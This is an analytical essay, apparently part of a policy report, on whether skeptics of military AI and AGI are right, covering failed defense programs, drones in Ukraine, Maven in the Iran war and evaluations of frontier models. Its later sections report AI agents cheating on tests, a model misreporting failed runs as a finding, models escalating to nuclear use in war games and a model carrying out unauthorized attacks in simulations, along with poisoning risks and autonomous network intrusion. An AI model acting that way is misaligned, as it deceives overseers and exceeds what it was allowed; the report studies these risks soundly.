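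Defense Secretary Robert Gates canceled the vehicles in April 2009, and the Pentagon later canceled the rest of the program. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* reports that he thought their design did not reflect the lessons of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that he wanted more confidence in vehicles expected to cost over $87 billion in total. The Army had spent only a fraction of that amount. Some of the equipment was continued in other programs, and the Pentagon approved a first batch for production while admitting that it was unreliable, as GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* reported in 2010.

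The Lexington Institute's *Future Combat System* attributes the program's collapse to a recurring pattern of "hype and regret" in defense programs. This criticism of how the Pentagon buys weapons is a good reason to distrust a huge contract for an "AGI-ready" army, but it is little evidence of when AGI will arrive.

### The comparison with fusion

*What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* (Donovan, 2025) compares the promises made about superintelligence with those made about fusion energy, an example from outside the armed forces. Cole Donovan, a former White House science official and longtime supporter of fusion, writes that in both cases a technological revolution is always said to be one round of investment away. He says such promises divert money from the hard engineering problems toward quick wins.

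Donovan thinks superintelligence is in a worse position than fusion. Fusion researchers know what they are aiming for, whereas nobody knows how to measure a superintelligence or whether today's chips and models are the right way to build one.

A bigger weakness of the comparison is that AI is useful long before it becomes AGI, whereas a fusion plant can't sell any electricity until nearly all of it works. This difference favors AI, and it lets people judge AI's progress from products they already use. In December 2025, Donovan described current AI as "fancy predictive text models that are bad at math", a description that the mathematical results of 2026 soon made obsolete.

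### Technologies that proved the doubters wrong

The skeptics chose their cases knowing how they ended. Someone with the opposite view could make an equally impressive list.

Laser-guided bombs were part of the spending on Igloo White, but Nalty says they struck with deadly accuracy when the operator could find the target and keep the laser on it. American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against North Vietnam's Thanh Hoa bridge before laser-guided bombs brought it down in 1972.

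GPS would also be on a list of defense technologies that once looked oversold. In 1979 the Pentagon cut about 30 percent from the program's budget for the next several years, and planners reduced the number of satellites. But in 1991 American troops used GPS to find their way across the Iraqi desert.

Armed drones had an even less promising start. The Army spent over $1 billion on a reconnaissance drone called Aquila before giving up on it in the late 1980s. In 2001, American Predator drones began firing missiles in Afghanistan. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded in February 2025, put the hit rate of Ukraine's cheap precision weapons above 80 percent.

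This list is just as biased as the skeptics' list. To find out how often bold defense promises come true, a researcher would have to take every major program the Pentagon was funding in a given year, such as 1985, write down what each one promised and by when, and count the successes. The count would also depend on when it was made, since Strategic Computing looked like a failure in 1993 but a partial success by 2010.

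### Whether today's AI fits the pattern

The four failures have less in common than the analogy suggests.

| Case | Clear requirement? | Realistic testing? | One large program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igloo White | Yes: cut the flow of supplies | Yes, in combat | Yes |
| Strategic Computing | Only in broad terms | Demonstrations, but no combat | Yes |
| Network-centric warfare | No | Partly, in Iraq and Afghanistan | No |
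| Future Combat Systems | No | Not of the whole concept | Yes |
| Today's general-purpose AI | No, if the goal is AGI | Daily public use, but much less in war | No, several competing companies |

In all four cases, the government was both the customer and the main judge of the results. An officer who distrusted the sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail could not switch to a competitor's product, whereas people who use AI at work can, and they notice quickly when a model is no good.

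Most of the money is now also private. Lindsay quotes a Morgan Stanley forecast of $3 trillion in American data-center investment by 2029, about 3,000 times the budget of Strategic Computing, without adjusting for inflation. Lindsay suspects a bubble. But while Congress can end a program it funds in a single budget, today's models would still work and be available after a stock market crash.

Military use has also gone further than some skeptics expected. The Next Web's *Military experts fear the Pentagon's been sucked into the AI hype machine* (2021) reported a warning from Marc Losito, a Special Forces soldier, and John Anderson that the Pentagon was bringing an "AI winter" on itself. ChatGPT appeared 18 months later. In December 2025, Breaking Defense's *Artificial intelligence is everywhere* described AI as an everyday tool for soldiers, planners and state-sponsored hackers. Senior American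 officials said that Maven helped to choose targets and weapons in the 2026 war with Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Neither Strategic Computing's battle manager nor the Future Combat Systems brigade had anything like that role. Igloo White did, but it ran a bombing campaign for years without achieving its purpose.

Lindsay's point that war lacks the favorable conditions of commerce still applies, and some military projects could repeat the old mistakes. If the Pentagon hired one contractor to build a secret AI commander and never tested it against a live opponent, the project would closely resemble Future Combat Systems, however good the model was.

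Past failures should count for less when there is good direct evidence about a new system. Suppose, using invented numbers, that only one in five ambitious defense technologies delivers what its promoters promise. If a new system passes a test that 80 percent of sound systems and 10 percent of unsound ones would pass, its chance of delivering rises from 20 to 67 percent, so one good test outweighs the poor record. If the test is a staged demonstration that 80 percent of sound systems and 60 percent of unsound ones would pass, the chance rises only to 25 percent.

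The direct evidence that AI can write software and find security flaws is so strong that Igloo White gives little reason to doubt it. Forecasts that AGI will arrive within a few years have weaker support because they extend a trend beyond what anyone has observed, and past overconfidence about defense technologies is a fair reason to widen the range of dates. This history should count most against the claim that AGI would let one state disarm another, which nobody has tested, even crudely.

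## What the wars in Ukraine and Iran show

Both armies in the Ukraine war have added modest amounts of AI to cheap drones, and the United States has used AI to help choose thousands of targets in its war against Iran. Skeptics see both wars as evidence that having the most capable AI matters less than producing enough weapons and using them well.

### Millions of drones, most of which miss

The typical weapon in Ukraine is now the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small aircraft that costs a few hundred dollars and often carries an explosive. The pilot uses its camera to steer it into the target. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, estimates that Russia produced around two million FPV drones in 2025 and Ukraine closer to three million. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) puts Ukraine's capacity at 10 million drones a year, although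 factories need orders and parts to produce that many.

Small drones now cause around 80 percent of battlefield casualties, according to The Kyiv Independent (2026). In *Drone Wars*, the British politician Tugendhat notes that President Zelenskyy has given about the same share for Russian losses. The KSE Institute says drones engaged 80 to 85 percent of frontline targets in 2025, which is a measure of attacks rather than casualties. Ukraine has an interest in promoting its drones, and outsiders can't check these numbers properly. But the drones film their own attacks, so the records are probably better than those for artillery.

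*Ukraine War Tactics In 2024* (Watling and Reynolds, 2025), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones did not reach their targets. Those that hit armored vehicles usually failed to destroy them. Even so, small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment.

More recent Ukrainian claims are slightly more favorable. Ukraine said its drones hit 107,000 targets in December 2025, according to Forces News (2026). If Ukraine used FPV drones as fast as it made them, at three million a year or 250,000 a month, it hit about 43 targets for every 100 drones. This comparison is crude, because some drones drop bombs and return to be used again, and several drones may hit the same target.

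Long-range drones do worse against good defenses. RUSI estimates that around 10% of Ukraine's strike drones reach their targets when attacking well-defended sites inside Russia, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Ukraine increasingly looks for undefended sites instead, especially ones with fuel or other flammable material, where a few hits can start a large fire.

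### Jamming and two ways around it

An ordinary FPV drone receives its pilot's commands by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and the drone loses the commands when the noise is much stronger. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, which favors the defender. If the pilot is 10 kilometers away and a jammer of equal power is on a truck 100 meters ahead, the jammer's signal at the drone is 10,000 times stronger. The drone therefore tends to lose contact just before it arrives. Pilots respond by switching frequencies, and defenders then jam more of them, which takes more power and equipment.

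The simplest way to avoid jamming is to control a drone through a cable. A fiber-optic drone carries a spool of thin glass fiber that unwinds as it flies. Commands and video travel through the fiber, so there is no radio link to jam or to give away the pilot's position. But the spool adds weight and limits the drone's range, and the fiber can snag or break. Defenders have hung nets over supply roads and tried to shoot the drones down. Russia began using fiber-optic drones in combat in 2024, and Ukraine was making them in large numbers about a year later.

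The other way is to let the drone finish the attack on its own, which is called terminal guidance:

1. The pilot flies the drone toward the target by radio and marks the target on the screen.
2. A small computer on the drone stores what the target looks like.
3. The computer searches each new camera image for the best match and steers to keep the match in the center.
4. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone keeps going.

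Smoke, a decoy or a poor camera can make the drone lose its target or hit the wrong thing. But Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) quotes the researcher Kateryna Bondar as saying that, when they work, such systems often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. That is plausible. If each drone has a 25 percent chance of hitting, eight drones give a 90 percent chance of at least one hit. If the chance per drone rises to 75 percent, two drones give a 94 percent chance.

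The AI in drones used in Ukraine is useful but far from AGI. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from June 2025, explains that a person still had to identify the target and retrain the software for unfamiliar conditions. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* attributes the limits on autonomy partly to hardware. Frontier models have improved greatly since 2025, but they run on expensive chips in data centers. A drone that explodes on its first flight needs a cheap chip, and it can't rely on a data center when the enemy is jamming its radio.

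Neither side keeps an advantage for long. In January 2026, Russia intensified its attacks on Ukrainian supply lines after fitting large numbers of drones with Starlink satellite terminals, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. In early February, SpaceX, which runs Starlink, worked with Ukraine to cut off terminals not on an approved list. Russia is also catching up in AI guidance, which Bondar (2026) examines in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

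### Whether drones have changed war fundamentally

Stephen Biddle applied his theory of battle to Ukraine in "Back in the Trenches", a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay that Vandenbroeck reposted. He was responding to people such as the strategist T. X. Hammes, who saw "a genuine military revolution" in drones, AI and quickly adapted commercial technology. Biddle's main point, as in *Military Power*, is that tactics matter more than weapons. Troops who spread out and dig in suffer much less than troops bunched up in the open, so new weapons perform much worse in battle than on a test range.

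His evidence was that losses in Ukraine were not unusual. Both sides had lost a large share of their tanks, but the British lost 98 percent of theirs in four days at the Battle of Amiens in 1918, and Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had owned at the start of the year. The results of attacks also varied far more than the technology did. Ukraine broke through thinly held lines near Kharkiv in September 2022, then made little progress in 2023 against deep minefields and well-prepared trenches.

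Biddle has long made this kind of argument. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* recalls that in 2004 he listed six inventions that people had prematurely called revolutionary: dynamite, the machine gun, the torpedo, the airplane, strategic bombing and the atom bomb. The atom bomb is an awkward example for AGI skeptics because, although it may have changed infantry tactics very little, it greatly changed which wars the great powers were willing to fight.

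In early 2024, CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* broadly agreed with Biddle. It concluded that drones had transformed the battlefield gradually and had given neither side a decisive edge, partly because each side kept countering the other's innovations. People still flew most of the drones, which were small and not widely networked.

The strongest reply is that drones have since become far more numerous and that the front looks different as a result. An April 2026 paper by the Carnegie Endowment argues that five trends in Ukraine together amount to a revolution in military affairs:

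- cheap weapons that are both accurate and numerous
- a struggle for the air that has split into separate contests
- growing difficulty in moving forces
- networked warfare
- rapid adaptation as a core military skill

Davis (2025) argues in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that cheap drones challenge the old principle of concentrating forces, because massed forces are now easy targets.

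Biddle's defenders can answer that armies are adapting as he would expect. Russian infantry, for example, now try to infiltrate in very small groups. But an army that can survive only by scattering has trouble gathering enough troops to break through, and that is a fundamental change. In *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, a 2026 RUSI paper, Kaushal finds that Russia has still not worked out how to restore its ability to maneuver. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russian advances largely stalled in 2026. So Carnegie is probably right about how armies now fight, and Biddle is right that the new weapon has not won the war for anyone.

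### Why skeptics prefer cheap mass to frontier AI

For the AGI debate, what kind of technology drones rely on matters more than whether they are a revolution. Horowitz, who opposes planning around AGI, also helped popularize the term "precise mass" for cheap, accurate weapons in large numbers. He can believe that drones are transforming war and still think that Washington focuses too much on AGI.

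Kasapoglu, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, says Ukraine's success with drones depends on expendable systems, modular designs, rapid adaptation and high-volume production. None of these requires the world's best AI model. According to Breaking Defense, Ukraine started with publicly available AI models and trained them on its own classified battlefield data. An American laboratory with a much better model would not have had that data. Tugendhat says Ukrainian commanders believe a thousand adequate drones matter more than ten perfect ones.

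Organizations also seem to matter more than any single device. Kaushal expects Russia's forces to improve more from the lessons they have built into reconnaissance and targeting than from specific weapons. In *Innovation and Adaptation*, Bolton and Nagl (2026) see great promise in new technology but find that every year of the war has reinforced the value of "mission command", which means telling junior officers what to achieve and letting them decide how.

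These are good reasons to buy more drones, but they don't show that frontier AI would be unimportant. Russia and Ukraine have had roughly comparable AI, so their stalemate can't show what a large lead would do. The war in Ukraine has also been a long one on a fixed front. Kaushal argues that in a war with NATO, Russia would have to do well in the opening period, so it has reasons to invest in more expensive weapons that can get through air defenses.

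Quick adaptation may depend on better AI. Suppose each army needs eight weeks to counter a new enemy drone. If AI lets one army do it in two, its new drones will stay effective for eight weeks and the enemy's for only two. Over many rounds, this advantage could be worth more than an extra million drones, provided the army could get new parts to the front in time. Current models can help speed up adaptation by rewriting a drone's software or analyzing a captured radio.

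### Maven and the war with Iran

The war with Iran is a better test of a lead in AI, because the two sides were so unequal. The United States used Palantir's Maven Smart System, decision-support software that grew out of Shanahan's Project Maven. It combines satellite images, other sensor data and intelligence records to propose targets and weapons, and people formally decide what to strike.

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. After three weeks the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The Arms Control Association cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

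Most of the evidence for Maven's contribution comes from people who like the system or have seen little of how it works. Al-Monitor reported that the Pentagon and Palantir would not comment on Maven's performance in the war. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were ready. Planners could have prepared much of the first day's target list in advance, so the figure of 1,000 does not show how many new targets Maven could find in a day.

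Frontier models had some part in the campaign. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. In June, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) described a court filing in which the government said Elon Musk's AI had helped enable strikes.

The bombing did not produce a victory. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) wrote in late November that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son took over. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, had reportedly told Washington that he had few targets left on his list. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that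 leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory.

This fits the theory that war requires human judgment about goals as well as good predictions. Maven could help find the next target, but it couldn't determine whether destroying that target would make Iran give in. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) concludes that strategic air power failed again, even with AI's help. His conclusion is somewhat more credible because he was an early advocate of information-age warfare in the 1990s.

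The failure is at least as much evidence about bombing as about AI, because air campaigns without ground troops have often failed to bring down governments. Nobody knows whether this campaign would have gone worse without Maven. Still, the failure counts against the idea that a big lead in military AI automatically brings victory over a weaker state.

### The strike on the Minab school

On the first morning of the Iran war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. O'Connor gives 156 dead, 120 of them children, while early reports gave at least 175. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission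 found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

Bloomberg, which spoke to people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation, gave the fullest account of the cause, and *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarizes it. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images taken years before the attack showed that the school had a playground, its own entrances and walls separating it from the base. Some analysts noticed the change, but nobody corrected the main targeting database, and Maven then recommended the site.

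People could have caught the error at several points. The last column of this table is a judgment about a hypothetical system, not an investigators' finding.

| Chance to catch the error | What reportedly happened | Would a more capable AI have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the record | Analysts saw the changes, but the database stayed the same. | Probably, by comparing the record with recent images |
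| Rechecking old intelligence | Officials ignored repeated warnings that it was out of date. | Only if officials had listened to it |
| Reviewing the risk to civilians | Specialists did not assess the site, partly because of staff cuts. | Partly, by doing some of the review |
| Approving the strike | Some staff placed too much confidence in Maven. | Perhaps not, since they might have trusted a better system even more |

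The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on three sources, that the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts about old intelligence and that officials bypassed them for "expediency".

How much AI was to blame is still disputed. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) lists reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the causes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people, although Shanahan warned in the same article against relying too much on a machine's output and cutting human review short. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know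 what role, if any, Claude had played.

A database error can kill civilians without any AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because their target databases had the wrong location for it. Maven probably contributed at Minab by speeding up targeting. According to Bloomberg's sources, it cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, which left less time for anyone to ask how old the information was. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such mistakes often come from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI that merely copies current procedures can speed them up.

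The Pentagon has not settled the matter. It gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, which ran the campaign. Lawmakers said the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command had held on to it since, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) described a plan to delay publication until after the November 3 midterm elections. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by November 26, so the accounts of AI's role rest mainly on anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame toward or away from the software.

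### From these wars to AGI

Neither war is evidence about when AGI will arrive, because that depends on laboratory research. A drone with a cheap chip would look much the same in 2026 whether AGI was one year or fifty years away.

The wars are better evidence about what would still limit a country that had AGI. It would need factories and ammunition, and its enemies would keep adapting. Its officers could ignore a correct warning, as officers reportedly did before Minab. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) emphasizes that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. That judgment will become harder if the machine is usually right and draws on far more knowledge than they have.

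But the wars can't show how much these limits would constrain an AGI. Maven mostly helped people do a familiar job faster, while an AGI might propose a different campaign altogether or advise the president that bombing would not work. Neither Ukraine nor Iran has faced an opponent with such a system, so their experience is weak evidence that AGI would not be decisive.

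## How reliable current AI is under test

Many skeptics also argue that the AI itself can't be trusted in war. According to this "brittleness" argument, systems that do well in demonstrations fail on unfamiliar data or when an enemy tries to fool them, and their operators can't predict when they will fail. That is a reason not to let today's AI make life-and-death decisions alone. Some skeptics go further and infer that AI with such flaws must be far from AGI, but that conclusion needs much more evidence.

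Researchers can repeat a test under known conditions, which nobody can do with a war. A test can show something a system can do or one way it can go wrong, but it doesn't give a failure rate for combat, where the enemy chooses some of the conditions.

### Four kinds of failure

Distribution shift happens when the cases an AI handles in use differ from the examples it learned from. The journalist Katrina Manson explained in a Carnegie Endowment interview that Project Maven began with computer vision, software that identifies objects in images. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that human analysts in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow.

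An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to cause an AI to make a mistake. In his 2023 book "Four Battlegrounds", Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies military AI, describes a test in which eight Marines tried to reach a robot that had been trained for days to detect people. All eight succeeded, two by hiding under a cardboard box. Developers could easily add boxes to the training data, but an enemy, unlike a natural condition such as snow, would then try something else.

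A language model hallucinates when it produces false statements that sound as confident as true ones. Suppose an intelligence officer asks a chatbot to summarize 40 reports about a port, and the summary includes a missile battery that none of the reports mentions. Nothing in the wording would reveal the error. She could catch it by checking the reports, but she asked for the summary to avoid reading them.

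Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defense system mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. Its crew had about a minute to decide, trusted the system and fired, killing both airmen. More recently, staff reportedly contributed to the strike on the Minab school by trusting Maven too much.

People can also overrule a machine. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles, as Rodriguez recounts in introducing an interview with Scharre. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because he thought a real American attack would almost certainly be much larger, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*. The article says no one knows whether an AI would have reached the same conclusion. A current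 language model probably would, if only because its training data includes accounts of the incident, but that wouldn't show how it would handle a new kind of false alarm.

### Commercial models in military systems

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker apply the brittleness argument to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They warn that armed forces that build on commercial models inherit the models' weaknesses. Companies train these models on more internet text than anyone can check, so an adversary could plant misleading material in it. Several military systems built on one model could then share the same flaw. The training data also contain personal information, which could help somebody use the models for surveillance and targeting. They conclude that armed forces may need to keep military AI separate from commercial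 models.

These skeptics base their case on how the models are made and on published security research, because outsiders can't test the systems that armed forces use. Their case is a good reason to look for shared flaws before relying on a single supplier. But a separate military model trained only on vetted data could still fail in snow. It would probably also be less capable, and it would lack the hundreds of millions of users who expose a commercial model's faults.

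AI companies may not know how their next models will fail. The Intercept's *AI giants work hand in hand with the Pentagon, contracts reveal* describes contracts under which the companies forecast the risks of coming models to help the department "avoid strategic surprise". Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, called their claimed ability to do this dubious.

### Language models in war games

On September 28, 2026, The Intercept published a report headlined "AI Almost Started a U.S.-China War". Even if the headline is accurate, one incident can't show how often AI would push a crisis toward war. Researchers have tried to find out by having language models play national leaders in simulated crises.

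The best-known early experiment is "Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, who tested five models separately. In each game, copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 kinds of action that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which governments would be unlikely to choose as an adviser.

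The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human players. More than 100 national security experts played a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and the models simulated teams facing the same choices. The models' decisions were fairly similar to the experts' overall, but could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made little difference to its decisions, so the models were poor at simulating particular people.

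The models in both studies are long obsolete. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had much stronger models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, even when losing badly. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when the game had a deadline.

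These models bluffed, kept track of what their opponents probably believed and judged their own weaknesses. So the erratic reasoning of 2024 had largely gone, but the models were still willing to escalate. The change in GPT-5.2's behavior should also worry anyone who wants to approve a model for crisis advice after testing it, because a test without a deadline would have made GPT-5.2 look safer than it was.

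The 95 percent figure is weak evidence of what would happen in a real crisis. Payne's games had no human players to compare with the models, and a game about nuclear escalation encourages players to escalate. A model may treat such a game as fiction, in which a missile launch has no real consequences. People treat war games this way too. Proud Prophet, a war game that American officials played in 1983, reportedly ended in a simulated nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions. The models in Payne's games also played national leaders, which is a different task from advising them.

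### Staff work and cheating

Most military work is much more routine than a nuclear crisis. Staff officers gather information, analyze it and write it up, and the research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own version of this work. For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026), it gave models tasks that its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. People then graded the output by the standards they would apply to an employee. Mantell and Stewart report in the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief* that the October round covered six models and 11 tasks.

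The leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the requirements on average. The requirements they missed may have been the hardest ones, so they may have been less than 65 percent of the way to doing the job. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. This mistake would be especially serious in an intelligence staff, where an analyst who made it with a broken radar might report that the enemy had left the area.

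*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard for an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 still averaged 82 percent, compared with 65 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for any plan to use AI to check the work of other AI systems.

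About eleven tasks at one demanding research group can't represent all office work, and the pass mark is strict. An officer who needs eight hours to write a supply report might need only two to correct a flawed draft, so a model that fails Epoch's test could still save a lot of time. It would save nothing if she missed a serious error, and automation bias makes that more likely. Epoch has also removed the task of making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try.

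A model can also cheat on a task it is able to do properly. A programming agent might, for example, rewrite a test so that its faulty program passes. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its "Frontier Hazard Tracker", which includes cheating rates for AI agents across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
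| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan designed the scenarios itself, and other tasks would give different rates. But the differences between models are so large that an armed force's choice of model could matter more than its general policy on AI. Even the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, is a problem over many runs, because an agent that cheats at that rate has about a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs.

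Good behavior in one kind of test doesn't guarantee it in another. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in September that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model that cheated least, carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### A test that two models passed every time

The AI Security Institute also published the best evidence against dismissing unreliable AI. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes how the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

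Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy contained no weakness deliberately left for models to find. The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the network had been through a security design review. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing, compared with about 43 hours and $429 for its predecessor.

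The models also had to cope with a situation nobody had prepared them for, which the brittleness argument suggests they would do badly. According to the institute, they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, none of which it had seen models do in its networks before.

The test was still easier than a real attack in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) fully describes the conditions. The second column of this table is partly a matter of judgment.

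| Condition of the test | How it compares with a real attack |
|---|---|
| The models' cyber safeguards were off. | Easier than for the public, but a government with its own copy of a model could also remove them. |
| Automated defenses were on, but no security staff were watching. | Easier, because nobody could notice the intruder and respond. |
| A setup error gave the models extra access to internal systems at the start. | Easier, although they had no login credentials. |
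| The models had no internet access. | Probably harder, since a real attacker could look things up. |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users. | Mixed, with fewer ways in but less to search. |

So the result doesn't show that either model could stay hidden in a defended military network or do lasting damage there. Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78 percent, but that applies only to this one network. If a ministry had decided to tighten its defenses once a model could beat a realistic, actively defended network, this result would not quite meet that condition. But waiting for a perfect test would be unwise, because the institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks the models can probably do more.

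The institute spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to last much longer. Specialists had overestimated how long AI would keep failing, whereas skeptics usually warn about the opposite mistake.

### What uneven ability means for armed forces

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened network every time but completed none of Epoch's office tasks to an employee's standard. People find this strange because a human who could break into such a network could usually do the office tasks too.

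How difficult a task seems to people is a poor guide to whether AI will get it wrong. The security company Irregular asked models to find new flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63 percent of the challenges rated easy, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but solved none at the top "Elite" level. Even the best models differ in their strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 at software engineering.

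Some failure rates have fallen very fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's easier network test, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts. By November, two models were completing a much harder network test every time. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. In tasks like these, a model can try things out and get clear feedback.

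Progress is slower on tasks where success is a matter of judgment, such as deciding which finding matters or whether a surprising result is a mistake. Enemy deception will also remain a problem, because a better model gives the enemy a reason to find better tricks. Automation bias may well get worse as AI improves, because an officer who hasn't seen an error for a year may stop checking.

How reliable an AI must be for a task depends on how much harm a failure would do. If an attacker has a 30 percent chance of breaking into a network on each try, and the tries are independent, ten tries give a 97 percent chance of at least one success. A targeting system that was right 97 percent of the time would have been wrong on about 30 of the first 1,000 targets in Iran. An AI can therefore be too unreliable for targeting but still dangerous when used for hacking. The attacker's advantage is smaller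 if a failed attempt alerts the defenders, but many attackers can move on to another network.

This limits what the brittleness argument can show about AGI. Under a strict definition, a model that fails at ordinary office work is not AGI. But Aschenbrenner's scenario requires AI that is good at AI research, where laboratories, like hackers, can often run many attempts and keep the best. Models could be useful for that research long before they are reliable enough to be trusted with a missile battery, though weak judgment about research findings would still slow them down, as Epoch's tests suggest.

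Unreliability might even have a strategic use. Payne cites survey experiments published in 2025 by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, which suggest that automated systems can make nuclear threats more credible by reducing human control. A machine might carry out a threat of suicidal retaliation even when a leader might back down. This could tempt a government to automate the decision in which a false alarm would do the most harm.

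## Whether AI companies exaggerate to win contracts and favor

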